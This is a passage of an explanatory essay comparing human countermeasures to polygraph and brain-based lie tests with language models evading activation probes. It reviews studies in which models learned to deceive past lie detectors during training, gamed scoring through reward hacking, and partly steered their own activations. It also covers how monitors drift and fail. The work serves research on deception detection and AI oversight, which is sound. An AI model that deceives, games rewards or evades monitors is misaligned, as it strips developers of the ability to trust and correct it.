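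The main alternative to a linear probe is to have a second language model check the first one's output. That checker has to be capable and trustworthy. Researchers built a model that judged other models' replies accurately but approved its own replies when they helped with biological weapons. A linear probe can't collude this way because it has no goals. It can also use information that never appears in the output, such as a secret goal the model always denies.

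The team also expects it to be harder for models to hide from probes than from a checker that reads their output. It calls internal representations "load-bearing", meaning that a model that suppresses them tends to become less capable, and says that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs.

If the team is right that a model needs the representations a probe reads in order to deceive, probes have an advantage over the polygraph. Human recognition is a closer comparison than sweat, but the evidence from it is less encouraging. People who kept a staged burglary out of mind had a smaller P300 brain response but could still remember the burglary afterwards. However, they only had to press buttons during the test, which didn't require the memory. A model that invents a reason for an illegal trade may need to keep track of the real reason while it writes.

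The FAR.AI team acknowledges that a linear probe can find only information that the activations encode linearly, that researchers may train it on the wrong representation, and that it may work less well in unfamiliar situations than a language model with broad knowledge of the world. The claim that probes can't collude with the model also doesn't imply that their classifications are correct.

### Premise 3: people needed only modest coaching

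The coached polygraph subjects had at most about half an hour of instruction, and the volunteers who concealed a number during a brain scan had even less practice. But the crimes were staged, the stakes were low, and some redesigned tests, such as the Complex Trial Protocol, resisted countermeasures well.

These objections limit what can be claimed about how often countermeasures work, but they don't refute premise 3, which requires only that modest coaching has defeated some tests. Different laboratories have shown this for tests that use skin and blood pressure readings, brain waves and brain scans. The National Research Council thought researchers had tried only a few of the possible strategies, and considered it entirely plausible that somebody could develop better ones, for instance with biofeedback.

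The more serious problem is that most of these people succeeded by strengthening their reactions to the comparison questions or irrelevant items, which wouldn't help against a fixed threshold. Suppressing a memory did weaken the incriminating response, but in the better of the two burglary experiments the P300 test still performed well above chance. For probes with a fixed threshold, the human evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that some people can partly reduce an incriminating signal when told how.

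The subjects also needed only modest coaching because their coaches had already chosen a technique to suit the test. A model would need to know which technique to use or be taught a suitable one.

Models could have an advantage over people in practicing to beat a lie detection test. A suspect usually takes a test once and learns little from it, while developers can run a model millions of times. If training teaches a model something useful, every copy has it at once, whereas a coach has to teach people one by one. But these runs only give the model practice if it receives some information about its results. Developers also benefit from copies, because they can restart a model from exactly the same point and test it again, while a person remembers the previous test and may get used to the questions.

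### What a pass is worth

Rosenfeld's first P300 experiment shows how a successful countermeasure changes the meaning of a test result. The secret acts cut the hit rate from 82 to 18 percent, and the false alarm rate was 9 percent. The effect of a pass depends on how often guilty and innocent people pass:

odds of guilt after a pass = odds before × (share of guilty who pass ÷ share of innocent who pass)

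Among untrained people, 2 of 11 thieves and 10 of 11 innocent students passed. Dividing 2/11 by 10/11 gives 1/5, so a pass cuts the odds of guilt fivefold. Among trained thieves, 9 of 11 passed, and the result is 9/10. A pass then hardly changes the odds at all. For a suspect who had a 50 percent chance of being guilty before the test, the results are:

| | Thieves are untrained | Thieves are trained |
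|---|---|---|
| Chance of guilt after passing | 17% | 47% |
| Chance of guilt after failing | 90% | 67% |

An examiner who relies on the test's accuracy on untrained people would put the chance that a suspect who passes is guilty at 17 percent, when it might be 47 percent. If the examiner thinks a guilty suspect has a 50 percent chance of having been trained, the estimate should be about 35 percent. These figures are rough because each group had only 11 people.

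The error could matter more for AI models than for thieves, because developers may use a pass as a reason to trust a model. The FAR.AI team hopes that reliable lie detection will let developers believe the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model has the goals and values its developers intended. If the model can evade the detector, a pass gives developers little reason to believe those results. The National Research Council found a similar mistake among US security officials, many of whom seemed to think that passing a polygraph test cleared a person of suspicion.

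### When lies are rare

Suppose a model writes a million replies, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 95 | 5 |
| Honest replies | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about one in 106 flagged replies is deceptive, but the probe has still narrowed the search, because the rate among all replies is one in 10,000.

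The assumed hit rate is generous. The probe in *AgentDecept* with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at a 2 percent false alarm rate, but only 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate. (The researchers counted false alarms by turn and hits by whole run, so the figures don't apply exactly to single replies.) A probe can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still have a low hit rate at the strict thresholds that developers need when lies are rare.

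The National Research Council's hypothetical workforce with 10 spies has the same problem. The strict threshold misses eight of them and is still right about more than 99.5 percent of people, but a test that passed everybody would be right about 99.9 percent. The looser threshold flags about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. The chair of the council's committee pointed out when the committee presented its findings in 2002 that even these results assume no spy uses a countermeasure.

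The council found that the share of guilty people among those tested matters more than the accuracy of the test. It considered a test with an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars. It calculated that 81 percent of those who fail are lying if half of the people tested are guilty, but only 0.4 percent are if one in 1,000 is guilty. A probe that works well in an experiment with equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies may therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use if deception is rare there.

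Doctors often deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph, but AI developers could have a language model check the flagged replies. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the deceptive ones and clears 99 percent of the honest ones. About 86 deceptive and 100 honest replies would remain flagged, which people could read in a day or so. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated errors, although fiction might mislead both. The second check also can't catch deceptive replies that the probe missed.

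Rare lies also make evasion hard to notice. If the model evaded the probe and the hit rate fell from 95 to 18 percent, the total number of flags would fall by only 77, from 10,094 to 10,017. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 by chance between batches of one million replies. Developers who watched only the number of flags wouldn't know that the probe was missing most lies.

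Developers have one advantage over a security agency. If a model gives 100 deceptive replies, confirming one of them would give developers a reason to investigate the model that produced them all. An agency that catches one spy may learn nothing about the others.

### What would decide premise 4

Premise 4 is that models have, or can get, the knowledge, control and practice that coached people had. Knowledge matters least of the three, because the volunteers in the brain experiments didn't need to understand the test. Researchers would need to find out whether a model can work out for itself what a probe measures, and whether training could replace a coach.

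To test whether a model can control the activations a probe reads, researchers could ask it to change them while still giving the same false answer. They would compare the probe's scores on these lies with its scores on the same lies told without the request. They would also need honest answers given under the same request, because any unusual instruction might shift the activations.

The main question about practice is whether the model gets any information about the probe's verdicts, and how often. Researchers would then have to measure how the probe's hit rate changes as the model gets more feedback, and compare that with the hit rate on a model that had the same amount of training but no feedback. They need the comparison because accuracy can fall for other reasons. According to the National Research Council, medical tests seldom work as well in general use as in their first evaluations,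 even though patients aren't trying to fool them.

Two further measurements would test the optimistic case. The first is whether a new probe can detect the lies after the old one has failed. If it can, the information is still in the activations and developers can recover it. The second is whether the model has become less capable or its lies less consistent, as the claim about load-bearing representations predicts. If models with plenty of knowledge and feedback still couldn't lower a probe's score without losing the ability to deceive, premise 4 would be false for that probe, and the success of coached people would be no reason to distrust it.

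## Whether a model can sense and steer its own activations

Coaching gave human subjects some combination of theory, a way to tell the questions apart, a technique and feedback. A language model's weights are fixed in ordinary use, so it can get these only from its training or the current conversation. Telling questions apart matters little for a model, because a probe with a fixed threshold scores each reply separately.

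### What models can know about probes

Researchers publish their work on activation probes, often with the code, and language models train on huge amounts of public text, so recent models have probably learned the general method. They may also suspect that they are being watched. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which leading models behaved differently when they believed nobody was observing them. According to *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026), developers already adjust models' activations to suppress their awareness of being tested, which would be pointless if models never noticed they were being tested.

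This gives a model roughly the knowledge every polygraph subject starts with, which is that they are being measured. In the 1988 study by Honts and colleagues, none of the guilty volunteers who knew little more than that and improvised countermeasures passed the test.

Knowing how the test works also helps a model less than it helps a person. Someone who learns that a polygraph examiner compares reactions to two kinds of question knows which reaction to strengthen. But a probe is a list of thousands of weights specific to one model, and developers compute it from the finished model's activations, so the model's training data can't contain it. Two teams that follow the same paper may also get quite different probes, because a probe depends heavily on the instructions chosen for the training examples.

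### Noticing an injected concept

A model that could sense its own activations would have something like a polygraph chart of itself. Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using nine Claude models at Anthropic. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought this way and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept.

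Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. The production models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made its answers incoherent. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed random patterns only when they were much stronger, and even then only 9 out of 100. When the prompt only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

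Other researchers have found the same ability in models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 percent of injections at one strength, again with no false alarms. After the researchers removed a direction linked to refusing requests from its activations, it detected 63.8 percent, with 7.3 percent false alarms. Models may therefore detect more than they normally report. The version of Gemma not trained as an assistant reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and looked for weaker signs of it in the probabilities of the model's answers.

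It is less clear what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. The models may still be able to sense their activations, but a general sensitivity to odd situations would explain the results equally well.

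A model's ability to notice changes injected into its activations would be a poor guide to a probe's score. These injections are large, artificial disturbances, and the most successful model in Lindsey's study still missed four out of five. A deceptive reply may differ from an honest one by a modest shift along one direction, and noticing that something is odd wouldn't tell a model how to reverse that shift.

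### Thinking about bread on request

A model might not need to sense its activations to change them. The volunteers who beat the P300 test never saw their own brain waves. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. In every model, the activations matched the word's pattern more closely when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, the match was above the normal level even when the model was told not to think about the word.

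*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same gap in 14 open models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Because even the smallest model showed the gap, the researchers suspect a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks the word as something to pay attention to.

Kowalski and colleagues measured this control more thoroughly in 25 open models, using 50 sentences and 10 concepts. They compared the strength of a concept in the activations with its strength when the prompt gave no such instruction, and divided the difference by the normal variation between sentences. They also asked each model to think about the concept in one particular layer. Five of the models show the range:

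| Model | Rise when told to think about it | Drop when told not to | Concentration in the requested layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.55 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | −0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Most models could raise a concept's activation a lot, and many could do so by degrees when asked for an intensity from 1 to 4. But they could hardly push it below its normal level, and none could confine it to a layer. The small drops may mean nothing, because the researchers used each model's best layer, and choosing the best layer gives a slightly positive figure even if the model has no control. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the best overall score, and newer models in the same family often did worse than older ones.

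Human subjects were also better at adding reactions than at removing them, but the effort seems to interfere less with the models' other work. Secret acts slowed people's responses, whereas Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials just as accurately while representing an unrelated concept.

A model can sometimes hide a concept just by returning it to its normal level. When Kowalski and colleagues told models not to think about a concept, several kinds of monitor mostly failed to detect it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a more promising result for monitoring. A suppressed concept was harder to read than one the prompt only mentioned, but much easier to read than one that was absent.

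These experiments are an easy case for the model, because it doesn't need the concept of bread to copy a sentence about a bus. But the FAR.AI team argues that a deceptive model may need the representations that a probe reads. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as deception might be spread more widely through the activations and harder to control.

### Learning from a score

Neurofeedback gives people a live reading of their own brain activity. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a person watches a circle and tries to make it larger. A classifier sets the circle's size from a brain scan, but nobody tells the person what the classifier measures. People learn by trial and error to produce the activity that enlarges the circle.

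Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method to Llama and Qwen models. They showed a model up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 depending on the model's own activations along one direction. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, or write a sentence that would get a given label.

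The models could sense and steer their own activations to some extent. They did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and they did better with directions along which activations vary more. Control was stronger in larger models and deeper layers, and stronger in Llama than in Qwen. But when the researchers supplied the sentence, so that the model could change only its activations, the effect was much smaller.

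A model can succeed at the writing task without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, it can write another sentence about kindness. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the input words predicted some of these labels as well as the model did. They also created labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality, and the model did little better on these than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

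They raised the same objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked models to report whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more. A classifier could predict the label at least about as well as the model from two names alone, such as "France" and "Rome" for a prompt that falsely says Rome is the capital of France.

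Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by telling the model to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times, with a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. They tested four models on sentiment, morality and truth, and measured both the activations and the model's own judgement of the sentence. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the result shifted significantly in the rewarded direction, but always by less than half a standard deviation.

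More than half of the 45 significant results concerned sentiment, so a possible alternative explanation is that good or bad scores make a model's activations more positive or negative without any attempt at control. The researchers rewarded positive activations in some sessions and negative ones in others, but activations drifted towards the positive in both. Models rewarded for positive activations therefore tended to receive rising scores, while those rewarded for negative activations tended to receive falling ones.

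Baldelli and colleagues ran the most careful test. They tested ten open models on 42 scores, most of which had no obvious connection to the meaning of the text, and scaled each score so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points. When Gemma 4 31B could write freely, it moved its own score by 24 points, but other models of similar skill could move Gemma's score just as far by writing sentences for it. When the sentence was fixed, Qwen3.5 27B's scores after 30 rounds differed by only 1.8 points between sessions where it tried to raise them and sessions where it tried to lower them. The difference was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B. The other seven models showed no control.

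The researchers then replaced these scores with those of six safety monitors, including one for deception, and tested eight models on sentences that the monitors flagged. Averaged over the monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed, though Qwen3.5 27B could raise it by about one point. The monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even when the feedback was random, so for these models an unstable monitor is a much bigger problem than deliberate control.

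### Why models in ordinary use see no score

In these experiments, the researchers typed the score into the conversation. In ordinary use, developers have no reason to do this. Their software computes the score outside the model, and the model can't see it because it receives only the text of the conversation. A model also loses whatever it works out during a conversation unless the system saves notes, because the next conversation starts from the same weights.

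If developers block flagged replies and let the model carry on, it could still get feedback from seeing which replies were blocked, though only a yes or no instead of a score. Developers can avoid this by sending flags to a human reviewer without changing the conversation.

Rovner's practised subjects could study their own charts after each practice test, so they had far more help than a model that can barely sense its activations. Without a chart, people are bad at judging how a test went, and such a model would probably do no better.

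### Nearer the informed subject

A model told about the probe is the closest match to a person who has read about the polygraph. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* tested this by having Qwen3 14B and 32B deliberately answer some questions wrongly and hide it. In some runs, the researchers also told the model that a probe was looking for deception, or asked it to keep the probe's score low. The models still gave wrong answers, and the probe worked about as well as in the other runs, or better. Similarly, none of the 12 thieves in Rovner's experiment who read the booklet but took no practice tests passed.

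In Baldelli's experiment, some of the models received instructions that named the concept the monitor detected and suggested a mental strategy, and they saw a score after every attempt. These are nearly all the advantages a coached human subject has, but they tended to make the results worse. Three of the eight models moved the score the wrong way, mostly because it rose when they tried to lower it. Like many of Rovner's readers, these models may have lacked a technique that works.

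On this evidence, a model with fixed weights is more like the informed subject than the coached one, and in ordinary use it gets no feedback. But the models tested against the monitors had at most 32 billion parameters, and today's most capable models are far stronger. Size alone doesn't predict what those models could do. The most capable models Lindsey tested were the best at noticing injected concepts, but several recent models that Kowalski and colleagues tested were among the worst at controlling their activations. Kowalski and colleagues also didn't search for better instructions, so they regard their figures as a minimum and recommend testing every new generation of models.

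Practice time may also matter. People have learned to control the activity of a single neuron through neurofeedback, but Ji-An and colleagues point out that such experiments usually take hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't change in this way.

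## What training adds that coaching does not

Training changes a model's weights, which no conversation can do. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make replies like the highly rewarded ones more likely. If a lie detector's verdict affects the reward, the model can adapt to the detector without knowing that it exists.

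A coached person has to understand an instruction and carry it out at the right moment, but training requires neither. Stick insects fool birds without knowing what birds look for, because predators ate the ones that looked least like twigs. Steven Byrnes notes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that something similar can happen to a model. If the model happens to deceive in a way that the detector misses, the reward makes it more likely to do so again.

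Rovner's practised subjects are the closest human comparison to a model in training. They had two practice tests and had to work out from their charts what to change, and few of the guilty men passed. A training run provides far more attempts. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a small model produced 256 scored answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. The model also doesn't have to work out what to change, because the training algorithm makes the changes, and they last into every later conversation.

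### Honesty, evasion and drift

Suppose a model tells 40 lies in 100 replies, and a detector flags 36 of them. Developers then train the model with rewards that depend partly on the detector, and afterwards the detector flags only 4 lies. This drop has three possible explanations, which a control model given the same training without the detector can help to separate. In this example, the control still tells 40 lies.

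| Outcome | Lies after training | Lies flagged | Lies flagged in the control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: the model has mostly stopped lying | 4 | 4 | 36 of 40 |
| Evasion: it tells lies that the detector misses | 40 | 4 | 36 of 40 |
| Drift: the signal has weakened for unrelated reasons | 40 | 4 | 4 of 40 |

Honesty, evasion and drift all produce the same number of flags. Researchers need another way to count the lies to recognise honesty, and they need the control model to tell evasion from drift.

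The signals that lie detection relies on can drift in both people and models without any apparent attempt to evade it. Practice made innocent men in Rovner's study look less truthful, although almost none of them reported using a countermeasure. In models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie with no detector involved, the signal used by one probe seemed to weaken.

The outcomes can also occur together. Wong and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In some runs, the penalty largely stopped the cheating, but the probe's scores were still lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. A developer who saw only the improved behaviour wouldn't have known that the probe had become less reliable.

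### When training with a lie detector produced honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI tested whether training with a lie detector makes models honest. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations, each with background facts, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

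The researchers trained a linear probe on 5 percent of the data and used it to help label the rest. If the probe flagged a reply, an expert who could recognise lies judged it. Otherwise, a cheaper labeller who tended to prefer lies judged it. Both labellers were simulated. The researchers then trained the model on these preferences, either directly or through a second model that learned to predict them. The model being trained never received the probe's verdicts.

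The simulated labellers gave an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that they preferred the lie to the truth was

P(lie preferred) = e^(value of lie) ÷ (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

This gives a 73 percent chance that labellers prefer an undetected lie and a 12 percent chance that they prefer a detected one. (The paper gives 5 percent for the second figure, which doesn't match its formula.) If the probe catches 70 percent of lies, labellers prefer the lie in about 30 percent of cases (0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 12), so a model that lied without regard to the probe would do worse than an honest one. It would do better only if the probe caught fewer than about 38 percent of lies.

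Yet when the hit rate was between 60 and 70 percent, models trained with one of the two methods lied in more than 85 percent of their replies. They must have learned to favour lies that the probe missed, and measurements confirm that their lies rarely triggered the probe used in training. They learned this evasion although nobody had told them about a detector or asked them to evade one.

Three conditions made honesty more likely. One was a high hit rate. Another was an off-policy training method, in which the model learns from a fixed set of replies. In an on-policy method, it writes its own replies during training and learns from their scores, which gives it more opportunity to discover what the scoring rewards. The results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, were:

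| Training method | Hit rate of the probe used for labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The third condition was a strong penalty for departing from the model as it was before this stage of training. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, strengthening this penalty reduced on-policy deception from a peak of 95 percent to as little as 25 percent when the probe caught about 68 percent of lies. The penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 91 percent.

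A high hit rate probably helps because it leaves few undetected lies in the data. At 95 percent, the probe misses only one lie in 20, which may be too few examples for the model to learn a pattern from. If so, more capable models are a concern, because they usually need fewer examples to learn. When Cundy and Gleave gave the scoring model access to the true rewards, to imitate a more powerful one, the trained models generally lied more at the same hit rate.

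The experiment is artificial. Every lie contradicts a fact stated in the conversation, so the experiment doesn't cover secrets that a model learned in training. The simulated labellers always leaned towards undetected lies, which real people may not do. The conditions that favoured honesty also have drawbacks. Off-policy methods generally teach models less well, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models could use such a strong penalty.

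### Larger models and mismatched detectors

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models told fewer undetected lies. When the detector's hit rate was 99 percent, undetected lies made up 34 percent of the smallest model's replies and 14 percent of the largest model's.

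The favourable trend arose because the larger models told fewer lies before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty kept them close to that starting point. The larger scoring models were no worse than the smaller ones at learning to prefer undetected lies, and at lower hit rates they were better. The trend may therefore not hold for a large model that is already deceptive.

FAR.AI recommends using only detectors with a hit rate above 90 percent. Developers can reach that figure with almost any detector by lowering the threshold, but this also increases false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes for the Qwen models on a different set of lies, the probes wrongly flagged more than 30 percent of the truthful replies in DolusChat at a hit rate of 90 percent. A probe trained on replies written by other models did worse, flagging more than half of the truthful replies that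 an 8-billion-parameter model had written itself.

These probes became unreliable because the replies differed from those in the probes' training data, not because a model had evaded them. Training can change a model's style for many reasons, and such a change could cause the same kind of error.

In a version of the method without expert review, the labellers reject every flagged reply, including truthful ones. When the probe's hit rate was high, this worked about as well as expert review, even with a probe that wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful replies.

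Both FAR.AI experiments ran the probe on the original model while it read the trained model's replies, so the main measurements couldn't detect changes in the trained model's own activations. As a check, Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained the probe on those activations. The rate of undetected lies hardly changed, which suggests that a fresh probe of the same type wouldn't have caught many more lies.

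### Results on cheating and false claims

Other experiments in 2026 used detectors to train away behaviours related to lying. Wong and colleagues first tried simple penalties on coding tasks, but the model still cheated in most runs. They then made artificial monitors by reversing a random share of the correct labels. An artificial monitor that was right only 70 percent of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Real detectors tend to miss the same kinds of case, which training can exploit, whereas random errors have no such pattern. A detector's accuracy before training therefore does not fully predict how it will perform during training.

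The researchers got better results by changing the designs, for example by using more capable language models as judges, lowering the thresholds and including easier problems. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced that agreement to the level of a model trained without the incentive. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge eliminated the extra invented facts, but the improved probe reduced them only slightly. These results all come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

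Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the reward in training a model to hallucinate less. Hallucinations are false claims that a model makes up, usually without any sign of intent to deceive. The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The rest came from other probes flagging doubtful claims, which the model then corrected or withdrew. The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't directly influence its reward.

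### Why the same detector can't check the result

A detector used in training tells developers less about the finished model. Matt MacDermott (2025) illustrates this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose that developers have 100 ideas for training a model, and only 10 would produce an aligned one, with the intended goals. They also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned models pass. They can save the test for the end and discard any model that fails, or they can train each model until it passes. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to make any failing model pass:

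| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% |
| During training | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

Used during training, the test has changed the models' results without changing their goals, and a pass gives developers no information.

This is a worst case, since Cundy and Gleave's models didn't always evade the probe and mostly became honest when its hit rate was high. But developers couldn't have used the probe to tell which had happened. One on-policy model lied in 93 percent of its replies and another in 8 percent, yet at the thresholds used in training, nearly all replies from either would have passed. Many of the dishonest model's lies scored higher than truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

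Keeping the test out of training also has limits. If only 1 percent of alignment ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1 to about 2 percent. Developers who use the results to choose their next idea gradually fit their models to the test, though MacDermott argues that this is much less of a problem than training on it directly.

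### Detectors kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend training with one detector and keeping another for the final check, which works only if the two make different errors. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the language model used as a judge in training fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by 34, 33 and 30 percent on the same runs. With so few runs the estimates are rough (the last could be anywhere from 12 to 48 percent), but the reserved judges clearly shared many of the training judge's weaknesses.

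This isn't surprising, because all four were language models reading the same answers with the same instructions. A probe and a judge that reads text might have less in common. Even then, keeping one of them out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a model's written reasoning can become less revealing even when the monitor used in training checks only the final output.

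Developers might instead train a new probe afterwards. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, guesses that this would usually work if the probe used in training had stayed fixed. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which might make the training more effective but would also push the model towards activations that no such probe can read. The FAR.AI check gives some reason to doubt that a new probe would usually work even after training with a fixed one, although the failure there may have come from how the replies registered on any probe of that type rather than from a change in the activations.

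### The dispute over training with detectors

Some researchers think developers should never use detectors of this kind in training. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz calls this practice *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), because developers lose their view of the model's reasoning when they most need it. On this view, a model that has learned to evade the detector is worse than an openly deceptive one, because developers have a reason to trust it.

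Nanda replies that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers already train on a model's outputs, which can also produce a model that looks good without being good, and whether training on activations is different is a question for experiments. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. Training also tends to produce whatever behavior earns the reward most easily, so a detector that can be evaded could still work if honesty is easier to learn than evasion.

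Cundy (2025) says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that checking one long record of an AI agent's programming work for deception could cost thousands of dollars. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to save money by adopting something like their method of training with lie detectors, whatever researchers advise, so it's useful to know when it fails.

Nanda also doubts that there is much to protect yet, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as a final check. One commenter on the essay objects that developers will probably use any technique that appears to work unless someone has already shown that it causes evasion, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The objection has some force, because showing that a model has become honest requires counting its lies without the detector. DolusChat makes this possible only because every conversation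 contains the relevant facts. When a secret exists only in a model's weights, developers may have no way to count lies about it except with detectors.

The two sides partly agree. Nanda doesn't advocate using the technique on the most advanced models now. Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward uses in language models but supports research on some versions of the technique. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes using some of a varied set of detectors in training and reserving the rest for evaluation. It also suggests that when a detector flags a reply, developers teach the model the principle it broke, because penalising the reply is more likely to reward better concealment. Nobody has yet shown how to choose reserved detectors that won't fail together with the ones used in training.
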